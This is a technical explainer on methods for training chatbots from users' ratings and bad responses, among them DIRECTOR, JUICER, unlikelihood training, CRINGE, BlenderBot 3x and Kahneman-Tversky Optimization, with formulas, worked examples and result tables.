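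At each position in a rated response, the data contain only the token that appeared there, which provides the classifier head with no information about the rest of the vocabulary. Arora and colleagues added a loss term that pulls the other tokens' values towards 0.5, and this improved most of their results.

The DIRECTOR paper tested its method on labels for specific faults rather than for general satisfaction. In one test, the model had to respond safely to abusive comments from Wikipedia discussions. In another, it had to avoid contradictions in conversation. Separately trained classifiers checked the responses.

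| Method | Safe responses | Responses without contradiction | Seconds per response in the safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 61% | 77% | 0.23 |
| Reranking | 75% | 87% | 0.25 |
| FUDGE | 63% | 88% | 1.99 |
| DIRECTOR | 90% | 92% | 0.32 |

Human judges compared 150 pairs of responses and called 107 of DIRECTOR's safe, against 54 of the unguided model's. The safety test also illustrates that reranking can only choose among the candidates a model generates. Arora and colleagues indicate in their appendix that they used the same classifier to rerank candidates and to check the responses. If so, none of the candidates would have passed in the quarter of cases where reranking failed.

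Sharing one network between two tasks slightly worsened the language-model head's predictions. Arora and colleagues could avoid this by training only the classifier head, but then the share of safe responses fell from 90% to 78%. CRINGE, a later method, needs no classifier head because it trains the language model itself on the bad examples.

### A comparison on the same ratings

Abuse and contradiction are fairly specific faults, but a worker who marks a response unsatisfactory may have any fault in mind, which makes the rating harder to predict and use. In 2022, Xu and colleagues compared reranking, fine-tuning on top-ranked candidates and DIRECTOR as ways to use such ratings. Their dataset, FITS (Feedback for Interactive Talk & Search), contains conversations between paid workers and chatbots that search the internet.

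To get realistic requests, the researchers first asked 152 workers what they would want from a chatbot. This produced 1,108 tasks, from finding healthy recipes to choosing gravel for a driveway. Workers then picked one of two tasks and worked through it with a chatbot. They rated each of its messages good or bad, and for a bad one they also gave a comment, the cause and a fix.

The fix took effect at once. On its next turn, the chatbot used the worker's search query or selected passage, or the worker's corrected response replaced its own. Otherwise, a weak chatbot could have got stuck at the first step of a task, and the workers would never have rated its later steps. At the end, they scored the whole conversation out of 5. The dataset has over 210,000 messages from both sides of more than 14,000 conversations.

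Xu and colleagues used the first round of this feedback to train two chatbots, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR. Both have about 3 billion parameters and search the internet, but SeeKeR writes out the relevant information from the search results before composing its response from it. The researchers measured each version's share of good responses in new conversations with workers.

| Training on feedback | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
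|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Ratings, with reranking | 36.1% | 53.7% |
| Ratings, with fine-tuning on top-ranked candidates | 36.4% | not tested |
| Ratings, with DIRECTOR | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Written comments | 37.0% | 51.3% |
| Written corrections of responses | 40.3% | 52.2% |
| Module feedback (better queries, passages and responses) | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| DIRECTOR with ratings and module feedback | 47.0% | 59.1% |

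DIRECTOR's improvement from ratings alone was statistically significant at the 5% level for both chatbots. The improvements from reranking, corrections, module feedback and the combination were also significant for SeeKeR. These tests compared each version only with the untrained chatbot, so DIRECTOR's lead of about two points over reranking was not tested for significance, although it appeared with both chatbots.

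Binary ratings worked better than written corrections for SeeKeR and worse for BlenderBot 2. This may be because SeeKeR already produced a good response about half the time, so it mainly needed a way to select the good ones, while BlenderBot 2 needed examples of good responses. Xu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The comparison also doesn't show that one rating is as useful as one correction. All 38,523 responses in the training data had a rating, but only 6,601 had a corrected response, because workers who blamed the search supplied a query or a passage instead. The version trained on corrections could also learn from responses that workers had marked good, so it had some information from ratings too.

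With DIRECTOR and ratings alone, the share of SeeKeR's responses that workers blamed on the search query fell only from 11.9% to 10.9%, because a thumbs down doesn't show that the query was at fault. Adding module feedback lowered the share to 7.8%. Module feedback and ratings work well together because DIRECTOR can train its language-model head on module feedback and its classifier head on ratings.

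Training on ratings alone did not make whole conversations better either. BlenderBot 2's average score out of 5 was 3.09 before training, 3.00 with reranking and 3.07 with DIRECTOR. Fine-tuning on top-ranked candidates lowered it to 2.83, although the share of good responses rose. SeeKeR's score hardly changed, from 3.52 to 3.55 with reranking and 3.48 with DIRECTOR. Workers marked more individual messages as good but were no happier with the conversation. Adding module feedback raised the scores to 3.38 for BlenderBot 2 and 3.73 for SeeKeR.

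Xu and colleagues then retrained DIRECTOR on a second round of feedback, collected from the improved chatbots. The resulting SeeKeR model's responses overlapped slightly more with the workers' corrections, but they did not evaluate it with humans. They also trained the 175-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot 3 partly on module feedback from the small chatbots, and 64.8% of its responses were good, compared with 43.0% for a general language model of the same size given a few examples in its context. BlenderBot 3 had also learned from other dialogue data, so the feedback explains only part of the difference.

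### Repairing bad responses when few have ratings

The workers rated every response, which the public never does. To simulate sparser feedback, Shi and colleagues kept the ratings and corrections for a random 20% of the first-round FITS training data and hid the rest. This left 7,768 rated responses, 1,376 of them with a written correction. They kept all of the workers' comments, reasoning that people complain in conversation more readily than they click buttons.

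The JUICER method starts by training a satisfaction classifier and a second model, the corrector, on the 20% of responses that workers labeled. The corrector reads the context, a bad response and the person's comment on it, and writes a better response. The classifier then labels the other 80% of responses. For each response that a worker or the classifier marked bad, the corrector writes 60 candidate corrections, and the classifier picks the best. Finally, BlenderBot 2 trains on the good responses and the corrected ones.

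Some comments, such as "You are talking nonsense!", don't help the corrector because they show that a response was bad but not what would have been better. Shi and colleagues therefore checked how similar each comment was to the chatbot's next message in the original conversation. High similarity suggested that the chatbot had been able to act on the comment, and they kept the 62% of cases that passed this check. The share of good responses was nearly the same with these cases (41.9%) as with all the cases (41.4%).

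| Training of BlenderBot 2 | Good responses | Score for the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 3.09 |
| Only the 1,376 written corrections | 39.4% | 2.89 |
| JUICER | 41.9% | 3.06 |
| JUICER with DIRECTOR | 45.5% | 3.34 |
| JUICER with DIRECTOR, sparing shared words | 47.8% | 3.25 |

The last version addresses a weakness of copying a response's rating to every token, which is that the good parts of a bad response are also labeled bad. Shi and colleagues give the example of a response that agrees that watermelons are nice and then abruptly asks about the singer Harry Styles. The correction keeps the first sentence and replaces the second, but plain DIRECTOR treats both as bad. The modified version treats any token that also appears in the correction as good, which applied to 28% of the tokens in bad responses. Because it needs a correction, it would not work with ratings alone.

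With a fifth of the ratings and corrections, JUICER with DIRECTOR came close to the 47.0% that Xu and colleagues had reached with all of them. But the comments made this possible, and every bad response in FITS had one. They raised the classifier's accuracy from 75% to 95% and gave the corrector information it could use to improve the response. That classifier was right only 60% of the time for public users, so many of JUICER's corrections there would replace responses that needed none. The random 20% sample was also easier than real use, because public users choose what to rate, and a classifier trained on their ratings inherits the selection bias.

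The classifier's high scores for the corrections are weak evidence of their quality. For over 99% of the bad responses, the classifier labeled at least one of the 60 candidates satisfactory. With that many candidates, a classifier that makes occasional mistakes would accept at least one nearly every time. The workers' ratings of the final chatbot are better evidence.

### Classifiers in recent systems

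Recent systems train such classifiers on signals from users at a much larger scale. Meta uses predictors of thumbs up to help choose training examples for its chatbot characters, and it has also built a classifier that estimates how likely a user is to give a response a "love" reaction. According to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Meta trained it on a million conversations, 10% of which had such a reaction. The lack of a reaction in the other 90% isn't equivalent to a thumbs down, since most people who are content with a response don't react to it.

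High-scoring responses were often warm, emotional farewells, and the model was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones. Meta's researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style. As a reranker, it would tend to pick the friendliest candidate, even if another was more accurate.

*WildReward* (2026) replaces the two classes with four. Each response in its training data has a label from 1 to 4 based on how the user reacted, so a response that the user follows up with enthusiasm ranks above one whose error the user corrects. The model learns through ordinal regression, which uses the order of the labels but does not assume that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 3 to 4. It outputs a probability for each label, and the reward is the average of the labels weighted by these probabilities. If the probabilities for 1 to 4 are 10%, 20%,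 30% and 40%, the reward is $0.1 + 0.4 + 0.9 + 1.6 = 3.0$. With only two labels, this method would amount to a satisfaction classifier.

In *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026), the assistant predicts the user's next message instead of a score. It drafts a response, predicts whether the user would accept it, correct it or ask for clarification, and can revise the draft before sending it. Unlike a low probability from a classifier, a predicted complaint can indicate what to change. Training requires knowing how the user would have replied to every draft, including discarded ones, so the researchers used a simulated user that they could query about each draft afterwards. Real users reply only to the response they see, so the method depends on how closely the simulation resembles them.

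## Training the model directly on bad examples

Supervised fine-tuning can only make a response more likely, so it can't learn from responses that people rated bad. Reranking and DIRECTOR use them to train a classifier, but it has to run every time the system responds. Training the dialogue model itself to avoid bad responses requires a loss that lowers their probability. But as with REINFORCE, the probability taken from bad words may go to words that are no better. The rating also applies to the whole response, even though most of its words may have been fine.

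### Unlikelihood training

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, wanted to stop language models from repeating themselves. When their model always chose the most likely next token, 43% of the short word sequences it wrote were repeats, against 0.5% in human text. Their unlikelihood loss penalises a bad token according to the probability $p$ that the model gives it:

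$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}} = -\log(1-p)$$

The loss is 2.3 when $p$ is 0.9 and 0.11 when $p$ is 0.1. For a disliked response, a developer adds up the loss over the response's tokens. For good responses, the developer uses SFT as usual.

A language model gives every possible next token a score, then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. A small training step on the unlikelihood loss lowers the bad token's score in proportion to $p$. It raises the score of every other token $j$ in proportion to

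$$p_j \cdot \frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p_j$ is that token's own probability. Suppose a user wants a small dog that sheds little, and dislikes a response that recommends the standard poodle. After "A good choice is the", the model gives "standard" 50%, "golden" 30% and "toy" 20% (invented numbers). One step of size 1 changes these to about 32%, 43% and 26%. The model's favourite is now the golden retriever, which is also too big and sheds heavily.

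*A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) criticises unlikelihood training for raising the probability of irrelevant tokens in this way. Under the formula, though, a rare nonsense word gains very little, and most of the increase goes to tokens the model already favoured. The problem was also milder in the original use of unlikelihood training, because each position had a correct token from human text, which a disliked response doesn't provide. Raising the correct token held the others down, so with equal weights on the two losses, other tokens rose only if the bad token's probability exceeded 50%.

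Unlikelihood training avoids a problem with simpler penalties. A plain negative update, as in REINFORCE, pushes down hard even on tokens that are already unlikely. According to *SPS* (2026), this barely changes the penalised token's probability but moves probability from other unlikely tokens to the most likely one, which makes the model's output less varied. The effect is stronger when the penalised token is less likely, according to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025). The unlikelihood loss multiplies the plain update by $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability, so the update is close to zero for unlikely tokens.

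Researchers still use the loss. In *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply it to wrong solutions that a model was confident about, mainly to keep the solutions varied for later reinforcement learning. They give it a tiny weight because $p/(1-p)$ reaches 99 when $p$ is 0.99, which they say makes the updates explode. But this factor multiplies the probabilities of the other tokens, which then total only 1%, so the gradients on their scores add up to 0.99. Adding the penalty lowered average accuracy slightly, from 26.2% to 25.6% for a small model and from 38.8% to 37.0% for a larger one.

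### The CRINGE loss

Jiang and colleagues' own loss compares the bad token with the correct one, raising one score and lowering the other while leaving the rest alone. On Wikipedia text, it cut the share of repeated four-token sequences from 51% to 0.8%, while the better of two unlikelihood methods reached 14%. However, it requires knowing the correct token. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Cringe Loss*, replace the correct token with a guess from the model itself. CRINGE stands for "ContRastive Iterative Negative GEneration", and it handles each token of a bad response as follows:

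1. The model reads the context and the response up to that token, and scores every possible next token.
2. The training program takes the $k$ highest-scoring tokens, leaving out the bad one.
3. It draws one of these at random, with likelier tokens having a higher chance, to serve as the alternative.
4. It compares the two scores and adjusts the model to reduce the loss.

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CRINGE}} = \log\big(1 + e^{\,s_{\text{bad}} - s_{\text{alternative}}}\big)$$

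This equals $-\log \sigma(s_{\text{alternative}} - s_{\text{bad}})$, so it is the Bradley-Terry loss applied to two tokens, with the model's predicted alternative as the winner. If the bad token scores 3.0 and the alternative 2.0, the loss is $\log(1+e^{1}) = 1.31$. When the bad token's score falls to 1.0, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-1}) = 0.31$. The magnitude of the gradient on each score shrinks from 0.73 to 0.27, so updates are smaller once the bad token ranks below the alternative. Good responses are still trained with the SFT loss, and a weight $\alpha$ sets how much the bad ones count.

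The method depends on the quality of the model's guesses. In the dog example, the method would draw "golden" 60% of the time and "toy" 40%, so it would often promote the wrong breed too. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the model can offer reasonable alternatives.

A newly trained model makes new mistakes, which the old ratings do not cover. In the iterative version, the model generates new responses to the training contexts, and a classifier trained on the original examples labels them good or bad. The developer adds the labeled responses to the data and trains the model again.

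### Three tests of CRINGE

Adolphs and colleagues tested CRINGE on responding safely to abusive comments, on avoiding contradictions, and on FITS, a dataset of conversations in which workers rated every response from a chatbot that searches the internet. For the first two tests, they trained a 400-million-parameter BlenderBot model and used classifiers to judge its responses. For FITS, they trained BlenderBot 2 and measured how much its words overlapped with human-written responses, on a scale from 0 to 100.

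| Method | Safe responses | Responses without contradiction | Word overlap on FITS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on bad examples | 59.4% | 79.3% | 14.9 |
| Reranking | 74.6% | 87.0% | 16.0 |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7% | 92.3% | 17.5 |
| DIRECTOR | 95.2% | 94.7% | 16.8 |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 95.3% | 17.8 |
| CRINGE, iterative | 99.9% | 96.5% | 17.8 |

The 99.9% is partly a result of the test's design, because the classifier that judged safety had also labelled the model's responses during iterative training. CRINGE still did better when checked with Perspective API, a separate tool for detecting toxic language. The model's word overlap with human responses in ordinary conversation also rose slightly, from 15.9 to 16.6, so it had not simply switched to bland replies.

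FITS is the closest of the three to ordinary thumbs ratings. On it, CRINGE beat unlikelihood by 0.3 points, and a variant of DIRECTOR whose two heads share parameters also reached 17.5. A second round of CRINGE helped on familiar topics but lowered the score on new ones from 18.4 to 17.8, possibly because of overfitting. No human judged these responses. The choice of loss seems to matter more when the bad examples share a specific fault.

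### BlenderBot 3x and public ratings

In 2023, Xu and colleagues applied CRINGE to the public's conversations with BlenderBot 3 and called the resulting model BlenderBot 3x. They first experimented with a 3-billion-parameter version to compare ways of using the data. They trained their main satisfaction classifier on paid workers' judgements, users' ratings and safety datasets. The table shows the share of new responses that this classifier approved, and the word overlap between the new responses and those written by lab members.

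| Training data added | Approved by classifier | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 16.5 |
| All the chatbot's responses, good or bad, with SFT | 84.2% | 16.6 |
| Users' thumbs up and down, used directly | 85.1% | 15.2 |
| Labels from a classifier trained only on users' ratings | 89.5% | 16.8 |
| Good responses only, labelled by the main classifier | 90.3% | 16.6 |
| Good and bad responses, labelled by the main classifier | 90.4% | 17.5 |
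| The same, with a second round | 94.5% | 17.8 |

Training directly on the thumbs ratings lowered word overlap below the original model's. A classifier trained on the same ratings gave better results, probably because it labelled the millions of unrated responses and reduced the effect of some careless ratings. Adding the bad examples barely changed the main classifier's ratings but raised word overlap by 0.8 points. Overlap is the more informative measure here because the main classifier was scoring models trained on its own labels.

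Xu and colleagues then ran three rounds on the full 175-billion-parameter model. The share of responses that paid workers called good rose from 85.3% for the original model to 88.7%, 90.9% and 94.4% after successive rounds. Public users gave a thumbs up to 3.47% of the final version's responses and a thumbs down to 1.40%, compared with 2.12% and 1.63% for the original. Users complained less often that the final version was off topic but slightly more often that it was repetitive or made no sense, although such complaints were rare. There was no full-size version trained only on good responses, so it is unclear how much the bad ones contributed. The researchers also added rules to catch repeated phrases and poor punctuation, and accepted only labels of which the classifier was at least 80% sure.

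In a safety experiment on the smaller model, Xu and colleagues added BlenderBot 3's unsafe responses as bad examples, without good counterparts. In the most hostile conversations, the share of safe responses rose only from 59.8% to 64.8%. Across ordinary test conversations, the classifier's approval fell from 90.4% to 71.3%, and the model often wrote incoherent messages. The researchers suggest that the model had too few examples of what to say about sensitive subjects.

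They got much better results by training the model to respond to unsafe contexts with a polite refusal that mentioned the topic. To keep it from refusing everything, they used the same kind of refusal as a bad example in safe contexts. The model then responded safely 99.6% of the time in the most hostile conversations, and approval stayed at 90.4%.

Bad examples can push a model in a consistent direction. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, measured whether each training step moved a model towards the responses it would eventually give. Training on bad examples alone moved the model towards those responses throughout, though they need not be good. In DPO, which pairs every rejected response with a preferred one, the rejected responses had no clear effect of this kind on prompts like those in training. On prompts from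 another dataset, they moved the model towards its eventual responses only late in training.

### Which words were at fault

Credit assignment means deciding how much each part of a response contributed to its rating. If a user dislikes "The standard poodle is an excellent choice because it sheds very little", the only faulty word may be "standard", but unlikelihood and CRINGE penalise every token. The penalty is strongest for the tokens to which the model gave the highest probability, and these are often harmless words such as "is" and "because". Good responses contain the same common words, so SFT on good responses undoes some of the damage. This may be one reason why bad examples work best alongside good ones.

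Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, measured the damage from penalising wrong answers to mathematics problems. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a question and penalises every token of the wrong ones equally. After a single update, correct answers to some questions were barely more likely than before, or even less likely. The wrong answers to these questions were often nearly right, so penalising the whole answer also penalised correct steps. One wrong answer listed the primes below 30 correctly, but left out 29 when picking the odd ones and counted eight instead of nine.

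Their remedy, NTHR, uses the model's internal representations to find the tokens in a wrong answer whose penalty would most reduce the probability of the correct answers, and weakens that penalty. For a 3-billion-parameter model, this raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 33.9% to 36.3%. Removing all penalties did worse than standard GRPO on the one model where they compared the two (39.8% against 41.1%), so models can learn something from wrong answers. But NTHR needs correct answers to the same question, and unpaired ratings don't provide them. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Manvi, Hong and Frans, 2026) has the same problem, because its model estimates the value of each token after reading other attempts at the task and their rewards.

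A satisfaction classifier could assign credit without a second response. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) describes RED, a 2025 method that scores a response after each token and credits that token with the change in score. If the score falls from 0.7 to 0.2 when "standard" appears, that word gets −0.5, and later words that don't change the score get zero. The paper's own method instead uses the reward model's gradients to estimate which positions are most worth changing. Either way, the credit is only as reliable as the reward model, and a model trained on complete responses may score partial ones poorly.

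Not all methods exempt the harmless words in a bad response from the penalty. *Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, distributes credit unevenly within good responses but deliberately keeps the full penalty on every token of a bad one.

The user's next message can show which words were at fault. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, compute the probability of each token in the response twice, first without the user's next message in the context ($p_i$) and then with it ($q_i$), and compare the two:

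$$A_i = \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive $A_i$ and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. In one example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, the model responds "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they wanted only yes or no. With the complaint in the model's context, "YES" is still likely but the words after it are not. If a token's probability drops from 60% to 20%, its $A_i$ is −1.1. When the user's next message changes the subject, the $A_i$ values stay close to zero and training hardly changes the model.

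Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 real conversations selected because they contained signs of feedback. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and the model also improved slightly on instruction-following, mathematics and coding. Training on randomly chosen conversations raised the AlpacaEval win rate only to 50.7% and lowered the score for mathematics and coding from 14.0 to 13.4. A thumbs down without a comment would give the model much less information to learn from.

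More detailed feedback helps only if it closely matches the response. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) compares two kinds of feedback for training a model on its own reasoning. A critique that followed the model's steps changed only the tokens where the reasoning failed. A correct solution written separately pushed the model to change every token, even in correct steps, because its wording and approach differed. Training with the critique beat training with the separate solution by 5.3 points and GRPO by 16.1. A light edit of the original response may therefore be more useful for finding faulty words than a better response written from scratch.

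People or a model can also mark the faulty passages directly. *Text2Grad* (2025) used GPT-4o to critique each summary and pick out up to two good phrases and two poor ones. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* had people mark the passages, and they marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages per response but only 0.5 liked ones. They hardly ever agreed on the exact passages, possibly because they didn't have to mark every fault.

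Annotators took 455 seconds to mark two responses and choose between them, only 9% longer than just choosing. The researchers suggest that users could highlight passages instead of clicking a thumb. This would add proportionally much more effort for users, because a thumbs down takes a second, while the annotators had already spent seven minutes reading and comparing two long responses.

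## KTO: training on unpaired ratings against a reference model

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) takes into account how much training has changed the likelihood of a response, whereas unlikelihood training and CRINGE penalise a bad response only according to how likely its words are now. Like DPO, KTO measures this change by comparing the model with a frozen copy made before training, but it needs only one rated response per context. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) based the method on prospect theory, an account of how people judge gains and losses. They report that it matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters.

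### The ideas from prospect theory

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed prospect theory to explain why people who face a gamble often don't choose the option with the highest average payoff. In their account, people judge an outcome against a reference point, such as what they expected. Someone who expected a bonus of $1,000 and receives $600 may feel they have lost $400. People also become less sensitive to changes further from the reference point, so the step from winning $100 to winning $200 feels bigger than the step from $1,100 to $1,200. Most people are also loss-averse, which means that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases.

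Tversky and Kahneman's value function of 1992 combines these ideas:

$$v = d^{\,\alpha}\ \text{ for a gain}, \qquad v = -\lambda\, d^{\,\alpha}\ \text{ for a loss}$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the outcome and the reference point. They estimated from experiments with monetary gambles that the typical person's $\alpha$ is 0.88 and $\lambda$ is 2.25. With these numbers, winning $100 has a value of 57.5 and losing $100 a value of −129.5, so a loss of about $40 cancels out a gain of $100.

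The theory also covers how people misjudge probabilities, for example by overestimating the chance of rare events. KTO leaves this out, because a person who rates a response doesn't see how likely the model was to give it.

### From a rating to the loss

In KTO, the outcome is the implied reward, the logarithm of the response's new probability divided by its old one:

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

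This is DPO's score $s_\theta$ without the factor $\beta$. It is 0.69 if the response has become twice as likely and −0.69 if it has become half as likely. It can be much larger, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token of a 100-token response becomes 22% more likely, the implied reward is about 20.

The reference point is the average implied reward of the responses that the model would now write itself, which is the KL divergence from the reference model:

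$$z_0 = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\big]$$

If training has made the model more cheerful in general, its typical responses are much more likely than they were before. This makes $z_0$ high, so a good response counts as a gain only if its own probability has risen more than theirs have.

Ethayarajh and colleagues replace the power function with the logistic function $\sigma$, because the exponent made training numerically unstable. The value of a rated response is

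$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if the rating is good} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0 - r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if the rating is bad} \end{cases}$$

The curve is S-shaped, steep near the reference point and flat far from it on both sides. The number $\beta$ sets how soon it flattens, and the weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much good ("desirable") and bad ("undesirable") examples count. Training minimises

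$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big]$$

where $\lambda_y$ is the weight for that example's rating. Subtracting from $\lambda_y$ only keeps the loss from being negative.

The user who wanted a small dog gave a thumbs down to the response suggesting a standard poodle. Suppose that response has an implied reward of 5, the reference point is 2, $\beta$ is 0.1 and both weights are 1. The value is $\sigma(-0.3) = 0.43$, so the loss is 0.57. If training lowers the implied reward to −10 while the reference point stays at 2, the value rises to $\sigma(1.2) = 0.77$ and the loss falls to 0.23. The calculation doesn't require another response to the same question.

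Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that the reference point makes the model learn exactly what made a response good, because a crude change that makes many responses more likely also raises $z_0$ and so brings no progress. However, training treats $z_0$ as a constant when it calculates each update, so the reference point changes the size of each example's contribution to the update but not its direction.

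### Why extreme examples hardly count

Write $z$ for $r_\theta(x,y) - z_0$. A training step moves the parameters in the direction

$$\pm\,\lambda_y\,\beta\,\sigma(\beta z)\,\big(1-\sigma(\beta z)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

with a plus for a good rating and a minus for a bad one. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a weight of 1, the factor in front of the gradient is 0.025 at the reference point, 0.0105 at a distance of 20 and 0.00025 at a distance of 60. An example that far out moves the model about a hundredth as much as one at the reference point.

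Shrinking the update makes sense for a good response that has already become very likely, since the model has little left to learn from it. DPO's updates shrink in the same situation. KTO's updates also shrink for a good response that has become very unlikely, where DPO's would be largest. The rating may be wrong, as many public ratings are doubtful. But the response may also be correct and unusual, such as an accurate answer to a question that the model has learned to get wrong, and the loss treats both cases alike.

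Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO may fail to learn complex behaviour for this reason, and suggest lowering $\beta$ and making more passes through the data. With $\beta = 0.01$, an example at a distance of 60 from the reference point keeps 92% of the influence it would have at that point, so KTO also loses most of its protection against wrong ratings.

The protection is also absent at the start of training. The model and the reference model are then identical, so every implied reward is zero and every example has the full factor of 0.025. A wrong rating loses influence only after other examples have moved the model the opposite way, which never happens if most users make the same mistake.

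### Estimating the reference point

Calculating $z_0$ exactly would mean generating many responses at every step, which is slow. KTO instead reuses the responses in the current batch of $m$ examples. It pairs each context with the next example's response, and the last context with the first response:

$$\hat z_0 = \max\Big(0,\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i+1} \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i+1} \mid x_i)}\Big), \qquad y_{m+1} = y_1$$

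In a batch with a question about dogs, a request for a poem and a question about code, the program would calculate the implied reward of the poem as a response to the dog question, and so on. If the three values are 3, −1 and 4, the estimate is their average, 2. If they are 1, −4 and 0, the average is −1, which is negative, so the estimate is set to 0.

The original pairs would give a poor estimate, because people have rated those responses good or bad and training changes their probabilities more than those of ordinary responses. But the mismatched pairs also bias the estimate. The true reference point is an average over responses the model might write, and the model would hardly ever answer a question about dogs with a poem about something else. The model may learn to make bad responses less likely in every context, which makes the estimate too low. Replacing negative averages with zero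 raises the estimate, though it makes it less variable. The whole batch shares one estimate, even if the model has drifted much more on code than on questions about dogs.

Ethayarajh and colleagues reply that a person's reference point is biased too, since recent responses probably come to mind most easily. The two biases may still differ. If the developer has already used SFT on the same good responses, the estimate soon falls to nearly zero. The developer can then fix it at zero and skip the extra calculation.

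### Weights and other settings

Users may give far more ratings of one kind than of the other. With $n_D$ good and $n_U$ bad examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weights for which

$$1 \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_D\, n_D}{\lambda_U\, n_U} \;\le\; \frac{3}{2}$$

If there are ten bad examples for every good one and each bad example has a weight of 1, the rule gives each good example a weight of 10 to 15. BlenderBot 3x had the opposite imbalance, with about 2.5 thumbs up for every thumbs down, so the rule would give each thumbs down 1.7 to 2.5 times the weight of a thumbs up.

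The rule is rough and comes from experiments rather than theory. On imbalanced samples of three preference datasets, a weighted ratio of 4 to 3 worked best, but on UltraFeedback the best ratio was 1 to 1. For tasks such as preventing toxic language, where avoiding bad responses matters most, the KTO paper suggests that a ratio below 1 may work better. The weights can't correct for which responses people choose to rate. Counting each good example ten times also multiplies the effect of responses that someone liked by mistake.

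A $\beta$ of 0.1 works in most cases, according to Ethayarajh and colleagues. They recommend 0.01 to 0.1 for a model that has already trained on the same data and 0.1 to 0.5 for a model that is already very capable. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, matters more than any other setting. KTO usually needs a rate 2 to 10 times higher than DPO's because KTO's implied rewards tend to be much smaller. If the rate is too high, good and bad responses both become less likely.

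### What happens when parts of KTO change

To find out which parts of the loss matter, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, changing one part at a time. The table shows scores on mathematics (GSM8K), difficult reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard) and questions in several languages (TydiQA), along with how often a language model rated the trained model's responses above those of a fixed comparison model (AlpacaEval 2).

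| Version | Mathematics | Reasoning | Languages | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before KTO | 39.0 | 46.3 | 36.3 | 6.4 |
| Standard KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| Reference point fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 | 29.0 | 12.1 |
| Concave value function | 42.5 | 43.2 | 36.6 | 7.4 |
| Linear value function | 42.0 | 6.1 | 33.6 | 10.3 |
| No reference model | 47.5 | 51.6 | 36.8 | 9.7 |

The concave version uses $\log \sigma$ instead of $\sigma$, as DPO does, so examples that the model gets badly wrong keep their influence. In the linear version, every example has the same influence however far the model has moved, and reasoning performance collapsed. The version without a reference model saves memory by treating all responses as equally likely before training. It needed a weight of 1.75 on good examples and scored several points lower with a weight of 1.5 or 2.

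The S shape clearly mattered more than the reference point. All the mathematics scores are multiples of half a point, which would fit a test of 200 questions. On a test that size, the 4-point loss from fixing the reference point could be chance. However, standard KTO lowered the languages score by 5 points, while the concave version and the version without a reference model left it about the same.

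Small changes to the weights had large and uneven effects. With equal numbers of good and bad examples, raising the weight on good ones from 1 to 1.33, which is within the recommended range, improved the score on a programming test from 30.9 to 32.8 but lowered the reasoning score from 52.6 to 45.4.

### How much work the psychology does

KTO takes its reference point and S-shaped curve from prospect theory, but its most distinctive behaviour comes from replacing Tversky and Kahneman's curve with a logistic one. With $\alpha = 0.88$, their curve is close to a straight line on each side of the reference point. Between distances of 20 and 60 from that point, its slope falls by 12%, while the slope of KTO's curve falls by 98% when $\beta$ is 0.1. People in the gambling experiments still cared about large gains and losses, so those experiments give no reason to disregard extreme examples.

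KTO keeps almost none of prospect theory's loss aversion. Prospect theory weights losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, whereas KTO's default weights are equal and its recommended range favours good examples. KTO also sets the weight by the rating, not by whether the implied reward is above or below the reference point. A response rated good therefore gets the weight for good examples even when its implied reward is below the reference point, which prospect theory would treat as a loss.

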